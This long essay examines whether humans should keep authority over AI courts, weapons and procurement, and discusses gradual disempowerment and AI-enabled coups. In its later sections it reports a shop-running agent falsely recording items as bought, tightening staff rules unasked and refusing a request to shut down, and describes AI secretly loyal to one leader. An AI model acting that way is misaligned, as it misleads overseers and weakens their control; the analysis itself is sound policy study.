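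1. Decisions that coerce people are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand them.
2. Algorithms may reason in ways that people can't follow.
3. The more that public bodies rely on such algorithms, the less people can take part or understand.

Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are good.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the powerful owe everyone, not only the person on trial, an explanation of how they decide. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority, and they can't tell without that explanation. A private letter to the nurse would not meet this requirement, however clear it was.

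The AI court could publish its reasons, so the most obvious versions of both arguments do not apply to it. A harder case would be a court that is more accurate because it notices patterns no human could follow. Parliament could forbid that court to convict people on the basis of those patterns, and accept a few more errors as a result.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* makes a different argument against Danaher. It holds that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to breaches of duties and rights. AI decision-makers don't seem to have the relevant duties, so the standards for human government may not apply to them. But even if the AI judge has no duties to the nurse, the people who gave it power over her still do.

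They may not owe her a human judge. According to *Public Conception of Political Authority*, an institution has legitimate authority when it acts "in our name" and not merely for our benefit, which requires its rules to reflect the citizens' own perspective. An elected parliament could write the law that the AI court applies, read the court's published judgements, and change the law or close the court. The court's authority would then come from citizens through parliament, and a machine could still make the final decision.

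The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that human officials who object and judges who block orders slow down those in power, which protects the public from hasty or tyrannical decisions. Engineers could build an AI judge that refuses unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the software could change how it rules in every courtroom at once, whereas a government has to replace human judges one at a time.

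### Sentences without a right answer

"Half as many mistakes" makes sense for whether the nurse took the morphine, but less so for her sentence. Prison might deter other nurses, while treatment might cure her addiction, and neither may seem better. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly better treatment programme would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". A calculation can't find the right answer if there isn't one, and Chang thinks that people choose between such options by committing themselves to one.

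In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines should take over because people decide so badly. They hold that this argument leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

But if prison and treatment are on a par, a machine that picks one has made no mistake, and it's hard to see how the nurse has a complaint. But if the AI court always chooses prison when the options are on a par, then over thousands of cases the country has a policy of favouring deterrence over treatment that nobody adopted. Parliament could prevent this by debating the question and writing the answer into sentencing rules, as many countries partly do for human judges. Somebody would have to revisit the rules when unforeseen cases came up. People would have to do all this work, but it doesn't require a person in the nurse's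 courtroom.

### Condemning and killing

Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking fine, expresses condemnation. The AI court can produce the words "What you did was wrong" when it sentences the nurse, but if nothing matters to the system, perhaps nobody has condemned her.

A court condemns on behalf of the community, so condemnation doesn't depend on the judge's own feelings. A judge who thinks the drug laws are foolish still condemns a nurse by sentencing her under them. If people made the law, know roughly how the court applies it and stand by the results, a machine could deliver their condemnation, much as a printed form delivers a court's summons. The objection that a machine can't condemn anyone becomes serious only if people have stopped paying attention to the court, because then the community has no view for the court to deliver.

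Many people feel more strongly about killing. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful executions, argued that letting machines decide whom to kill could offend human dignity, because a person should at least have deliberated over each death. Sparrow's point about what we owe even our enemies is related. However, armies already kill with artillery and mines, and whoever fires a shell into a wood may never have thought about the people in it. Being shot by a frightened conscript isn't obviously more dignified than being shot by a careful machine. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians, a commander who refused to use them would owe an explanation to the families of the civilians who died as a result.

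The dignity argument does succeed against one kind of weapon, a machine that hunts particular people from a list. Somebody has singled out those people for death, and they have at least as strong a claim to another person's attention as the nurse does. The argument has little force against a ship's defences when they are shooting at missiles rather than people. A missile that travels a kilometre a second and appears 20 kilometres away leaves the crew 20 seconds, and they would die if approving each shot took longer than that.

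### What the worse judge costs

In the two courts, human judges convict 50 more innocent people a year than machines do. If each serves four years, every year's trials add 200 years of wrongful imprisonment. Human judges also let 150 more guilty people go free each year, and some of them will hurt somebody.

A society may reasonably accept less accuracy to protect other values. Courts already refuse confessions that the police got by torture, even when other evidence shows they are true. But suppose a human court would convict 100 innocent people and an AI court would convict 50. Anyone who prefers the human court should be able to justify that choice to the 50 additional people it would convict. That would be easier if the AI court convicted 99 innocent people instead of 50.

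According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered the possible justifications for a general right to a human decision and found them all inadequate. He proposed that people should instead insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. For machines, this means a right to a "well-calibrated" decision. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. This standard suits predictions better than sentencing. Huq's case is strong against a *general* right, because most official decisions are more like buying pumps than sending someone to prison, but it leaves room for a narrower right covering a few kinds of decision.

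If the nurse could choose her court as a compromise, asking for a human judge would look like an admission of guilt. An innocent defendant would have good reason to choose the AI, which would convict her 2.5% of the time instead of 5%. A guilty defendant would do better with the human judge, who would acquit her twice as often. People who wanted a human judge only for the chance of mercy would therefore find it risky to ask for one.

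Letting people choose between a human and a machine also tends to favour those with money. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' ability to avoid automated treatment, such as human lawyers for the well-off and human review of social media posts for a select few. If human judges became a luxury, rich defendants might still choose them over more accurate machines because humans are easier to charm.

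### Deciding, or hearing an appeal

Some of these arguments don't require a human to make the initial decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the procedural protections of American law. If the nurse wants somebody to listen, explain and correct mistakes, a human who hears appeals can do that. Conflicts of value and the need to connect decisions to the governed don't require a human at every trial either, as long as people write the rules and can change them.

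But a less accurate human judge who hears appeals will do more harm than good by simply replacing the AI's verdicts with their own. Suppose the human rehears all 10,000 cases, and the two judges' errors are independent. They will disagree in about 584 cases, and the AI will be right in two thirds of those. An appeal judge should therefore look for particular things, such as new evidence or a reason for mercy that the rules didn't foresee.

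A human veto over convictions is different. If nobody goes to prison unless both judges find them guilty, the figures change as follows.

| | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge alone | 100 | 300 |
| AI judge alone | 50 | 150 |
| Both must convict | 2 or 3 | About 444 |

The same lying witness can often mislead both the human and the machine, so the real gain would be smaller than this. Still, people who think it much worse to imprison the innocent than to free the guilty have a reason to want a human veto, even though the machine is the better judge. A veto would also satisfy most of what is left of the moral argument, because nobody would be condemned without the agreement of a person who could be put on trial themselves. But this is true only if that person really considers the case, and human oversight is often nominal.

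For killing, no appeal is possible afterwards. Whatever human judgement the victim is owed has to come before the weapon fires.

### What European law requires

European law mostly gives people a right to appeal automated decisions to a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. But an organisation may automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the law for offering no guidance on how good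 the human review has to be.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a clerk who signs everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 by considering what determined the result rather than who signed it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number, while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer under Article 22.

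AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to read the transcripts and evidence in appeals over unemployment benefits, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign or revise it. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get reasons signed by a person, but a referee who spends five minutes on a case is mostly adopting the machine's reasons.

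Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires human approval of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

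AI that helps judges to apply the law counts as high-risk. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but isn't binding, so Europe has not quite ruled out the second court. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including those used in courts and benefit offices, and to 2 August 2028 for others.

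International law does not yet include a human right to a human decision. Shany (2023) found that advocates of earlier new human rights justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support, and applied the same tests to this one. Moral claims for the right are easy to find, but Huq's objections show that they are open to dispute.

### Human control of weapons

Military rules refer to human control but leave its meaning open. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the exceptions include systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A commander who switches on such a system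 for an hour has judged that it should run for that time, but perhaps hasn't judged any of its individual actions.

The United States and China gave different accounts of what their presidents agreed in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The Chinese wording sounds stronger, but it isn't specifically about weapons and contains nothing an inspector could check.

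Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. An expert group in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its draft of May 2025 would require human judgement and control appropriate to the context. The group works by consensus, so one country can block it. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution that pointed towards negotiations, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The word "appropriate", which the American directive uses in much the same way, lets governments agree on a phrase while disagreeing about whether a person has to look at each target.

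### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would oversee all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on a government website. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

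Albania called its Diella software a minister, but legally gave the responsibility to Prime Minister Edi Rama. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that Diella was not on the list of ministers because the decree appointing Rama had already made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a ministry of artificial intelligence called Diella. The Albanian Government also lists it under Rama's name. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person.

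Diella's avatar told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped with fraud, and whether it would be the programmer, according to Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption*. Rama said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. If so, any official who rigged a tender could still be arrested, as before. A later DW report said that Diella was still a chatbot and that there was no public evidence it made decisions on its own.

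Prosecutors have since opened a corruption investigation into the agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contracts under suspicion don't include Diella's development, and by August 2026 the case had produced no indictments. But the allegations expose a weakness in the plan, because the people who write the software's criteria, choose its data and maintain it can take bribes even though the software can't.

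The government has continued with Diella. In September 2026 Rama told the UN that it had created Diella to make the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). On 10 November, 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026) reported that he wants AI to run public procurement entirely. A week later he presented a new system of centralised purchasing in which AI will analyse risk (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). Diella will oversee the process, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

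If Diella starts to score bids, a company that loses a contract will need to know who set the criteria and which official can reverse the result. The decree names only the prime minister, who also controls the system and whose government awards the contracts. That keeps a human responsible, as Daley would want, but the company would have little reason to trust the appeal.

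## Whether human authority would last, and whose it would be

A law could require a person to approve every conviction and every large public contract, but that person might have little influence. Britain's government still acts in the king's name, although the king decides almost nothing. So even if people ought to keep some authority over machines, they may fail to, or only a few of them may keep it.

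### How people could lose influence

The best-known argument that people would lose control slowly comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require any AI system to rebel or seek power. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.
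2. As AI does more of that work, institutions need people less.
3. Organisations that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that keep people in charge.
4. The winners use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, which makes the trend harder to stop.

Therefore people could keep their formal powers and lose most of their influence.

The second half of premise 1 is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, so companies do well by making things workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A dictator can ignore elections but still needs people to staff the police.

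To support premise 2, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get more of their income from sources such as oil than from taxing their citizens, and so depend less on those citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for decent public services. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote out their rulers, and if AI made a state rich, its citizens might likewise live well but have little say in how they are governed. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

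Premise 3 can hold even if nobody loses authority inside their own organisation. Take two firms of equal size. One lets AI agents decide everything and grows by 8% a year, while the other keeps managers in charge and grows by 4%. After 20 years the second firm has 32% of their combined business, and after 50 years 13%. Its managers run the firm as they always did, but it is a shrinking part of the economy. (The growth rates are invented, and customers might prefer the slower firm.)

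Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. They would have formal authority but little real authority, like a buyer who approves whatever the purchasing agent suggests.

People can rely on AI without losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A minister who always takes the software's advice but could replace the software next week has given up much less control than one whose tax office no longer employs anyone who could run it without the software.

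### Whether owners would stay in charge

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income still goes to the people who own the machines. Competition gives owners a good reason to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but not to give those businesses away. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people.

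Davidson also thinks those few could protect themselves. If developers learn to build AI that reliably does what people want, the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask it for honest warnings and agree on limits. They would have time to respond because the change would be gradual. Handing decisions to such an AI might also be good for people, if it served their interests better than they could themselves.

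In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit answered that owners keep their property only as long as a state protects it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another participant replied that people who lose their savings can live on their wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position if nobody could earn a wage.

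Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they are loyal to the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they are loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why leaders in the first case wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders would knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI takes over afterwards.

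Owners might also choose to share their wealth with machines. *How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps, its proposed companies with human owners and AI managers, would speed up people's loss of power. It notes that the owner of a successful A-corp could rationally pay the AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The owner would keep the company, but less of what it produced would go to people.

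Kulveit compares future owners to Britain's kings, who once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects the money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much is collected or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This objection seems right. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that powerful people give up power without noticing or without a fight.

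Ordinary people might fight too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. There has already been some resistance in Argentina, where the governing party backed away from companies with no responsible person behind them, but the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflicts along the way.

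Davidson's argument that not *everyone* would lose control is the stronger one, at least if AI does what its owners want. But this would not help most people, who own too few shares to influence any company.

### Why control could move to headquarters

Authority could also become concentrated inside organisations. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens if AI can collect that knowledge. It builds on the theory that whoever owns an asset holds the residual control rights over it.

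Their example is a chain of cafés, but two hospitals and a headquarters will do as well. Each hospital has a manager who can put effort into learning what its wards need. Nobody can specify this effort in a contract, so managers make it only if they expect to share in the gains. Managers who own their hospital's equipment can bargain for a bigger share, because they could use the equipment without headquarters. The result depends on two numbers:

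- Local autonomy, α, is what a manager's extra effort is worth without headquarters, as a fraction of what it is worth with headquarters.
- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more that effort is worth when headquarters directs both hospitals' equipment together.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. In one of the six possible orders, a manager joins headquarters before the other manager does. In three of them, the manager arrives before headquarters and so can only work alone. Leaving out a part that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive to make an effort is therefore proportional to

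λ ÷ 6 if headquarters owns the equipment

1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2 if the managers own it

Headquarters itself always makes more effort when it owns the equipment. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if it also gives managers a stronger incentive, which happens when

λ > 1 + 3α

If local autonomy is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. So if joint planning makes a manager's effort worth 1.8 times as much, headquarters should own everything. If it makes that effort worth only 1.4 times as much, central ownership could still be better, but we can't tell from the formula. If managers are more independent, with an autonomy of 0.5 for example, the threshold rises to 2.5.

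This condition applies only if headquarters can use a hospital's equipment without its manager. In the world Hayek described, only the manager knows how the wards use the pumps, so headquarters can't use them unless that manager cooperates. Central ownership then brings no coordination gain and weakens the managers' incentives, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this by turning what managers know into data that headquarters can store and copy. It also helps headquarters handle more sites. In a version of the model with many managers, the required coordination gain doubles if headquarters can handle only half the sites instead of all of them.

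Older software has had effects like this. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. Debbi Fields, one of the founders, said a manager's job was to execute the plan and "not to plan".

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge some forces in the other direction. People may stay better at handling rare situations, and the law may require a human in some jobs. Distance also matters, since a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. But that example supports leaving decisions to a machine on the spot, which wouldn't give any local person more authority.

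The model also assumes that there are local managers whose effort is worth encouraging. If software learns on its own what the nurses need, the hospitals lose even that reason to give local people control.

### Staff who can say no

Besides supplying knowledge, a local manager can refuse an order. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about a small group having the most powerful systems to itself.

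Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs, and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance rises to 90%, because the copies all make the same decision. Real officials would obstruct the order less than this calculation implies, because they copy and fear one another, and many have carried out terrible orders. But software may also refuse less often than people do, as GPT-4 did in the die-rolling experiment.

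Losing human checks can matter in cases much smaller than a coup. A hospital director who wants to buy pumps from a friend's firm has to get the order past a buyer, an engineer and an accountant, any of whom might report it. An AI agent that does all three jobs might place the order without reporting it.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect leaders to have less reason to look after people as well as less need to persuade them. The curse they describe is that once AI does the work, companies and governments lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. They predict that firms will first hire fewer junior staff, then lay them off, and then lay off managers until only the top executives remain. A small number of boards may replace even the executives.

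Drago and Laine admit the last stage is their most speculative prediction. They also expect regulation, unions and the value clients place on prestige to slow the process in some industries. But even if a firm stopped well before the last stage and humans kept all the authority, only half a dozen people could be left holding it.

### What people still do in companies run by AI

A few businesses have tried leaving nearly everything to AI. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna effectively acts as chief executive, choosing the products and setting the prices. It also found painters, instructed them by phone and hired two full-time staff.

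The shop needed people for physical work because Luna can't paint a wall or stop a thief, Andon Labs explained in a statement quoted by blooloop. Andon Labs formally employs the two staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but that the law required a human notary.

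The two employees have little authority. Luna watches them through security cameras, and when it saw one of them using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules in the staff handbook. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson called this "dystopian".

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden, which passed a labour inspection. Petersson thinks AI could already fully replace the people who run a vending machine business, and could do the same for a company like Walmart in about two years and for health care in about five. These are guesses from someone who sells the idea. When about 25 journalists gave another of the firm's agents orders at the same time, it recorded items as bought when they weren't, then rushed to order everything the night before the items were due.

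The same agent refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Refusing may have been correct, since the journalist was not its owner. If it had given its owner the same answer, the owner would have lost the power to take back control.

At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded as an experiment, AI agents filled almost every post. Ratliff shared the job of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and hired a human intern who reported to another agent (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). But Ratliff was still "the one calling the shots", according to Futurism's *AI From Accounting*. In July 2026 Skyfall AI was looking to buy a small online business for up to $1 million. Its AI would run the business's pricing, marketing and finance with less and less human involvement (Gil, 2026, *This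 Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

Ordinary companies are far from this. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 9% of businesses said they coordinated several AI agents across their workflows. At ClickUp, a software company that does, employees have mostly moved from doing the work to reviewing it.

### Many jobs or a few signatures

Keeping people responsible will keep many of them employed only if the work of being responsible grows with the business. Most of what people did in these companies either doesn't grow with the business or has little to do with responsibility.

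| What people did | Why it took a person | If the business grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed the shop and painted it | Software has no body | Up to ten times as many people, until robots can do it |
| Founded and owned the business | Someone had to put up the money and choose its purpose | No more people |
| Handled the formalities of a lease | The law required it | A few more people |
| Reviewed the agents' work | Agents make mistakes | Up to ten times as many people, if they review everything |

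Reviewing machines' work is the best hope of employing large numbers of people. In the DevOps Paradox podcast *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), Viktor Farcic estimates that he can review about five pieces of work a night in his one-person business. At that rate, reviewing a hundred a night would take nineteen more people. But a firm that can get by with checking a sample won't hire them unless the law requires it.

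Legal responsibility alone requires very few people. One director can sign an authorisation that covers a million purchases, and British banking rules can make a single manager responsible for a whole department. This fits Daley's forecast of a few signatories above a large system of machines and Petersson's remark that a future chief operating officer won't have "that many colleagues".

The law could create more jobs by limiting how much one person may answer for. After reports in the 1980s of laboratories rushing cancer tests, the United States limited technicians to examining 100 cervical smear slides a day. Under the same limit, a hospital group that placed 10,000 purchase orders a day would need 100 reviewers. Patients might be safer, but the group would save much less by using agents and would have a strong motive to look for a way around the rule. Hiring the reviewers would also add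 no human authority unless they could refuse an order without risking their jobs.

### Ways to share authority

One remedy is to give a real say to more people, preferably people who don't all depend on the same boss. Two directors appointed by the chief executive are a weaker check on the hospital's agents than one appointed by the chief executive and one elected by the patients. In a country, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would give several institutions access to the most powerful AI, so that a legislature or a court could check what the government does with it. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individuals more capable and answers to them personally. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people in decisions too fast or complicated for them to follow.

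Giving more people a veto slows decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the harder companies will try to evade it. If only some countries limit AI, the richest economies could be the ones where people have the least control. The researchers therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Another remedy is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set it out at length in 2025 as "law-following AI". It would restore some of the protection that disobedient staff provide. If the model in the earlier example reliably refused, all 20 copies would refuse, and no leader could pressure one of them into complying. Designing agents to obey the law would also partly answer Kulveit's question about whom a government's AI should obey.

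But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal or add a hidden exception, so people outside the government and the company would have to test the model. A leader with a majority in parliament could also legalise the order before giving it. Even then, a soldier can refuse out of conscience. Agents built to do the same would protect people from bad laws, but they and the company that trained them would also have a veto over elected governments.

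The last remedy is to give people power that doesn't depend on their work. Davidson suggests the state could tax AI, give everyone some capital, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Someone with £200,000 and a 4% return would get £8,000 a year without the government having to redistribute money annually. Kulveit and colleagues would call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from the market by making them depend more on the state. The money also wouldn't give a patient any influence over the local hospital.

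A vote could do that. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 staff, and a third in many companies with more than 500. These rights come from employment, so they would disappear if a company replaced its staff with agents. Voting rights for the people a company affects would last longer. In 2003 England created a type of hospital trust in which patients and local residents could help elect governors, who had the power to appoint and remove the chair. The hospital that bought the pumps could let its patients elect a director who could suspend the purchasing agent.

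If the chief executive ignored that director, the patients would need a court to rule in their favour and officials to enforce the ruling. If agents did the officials' work too, the patients' votes would matter only as long as those agents refused an order to ignore the court.
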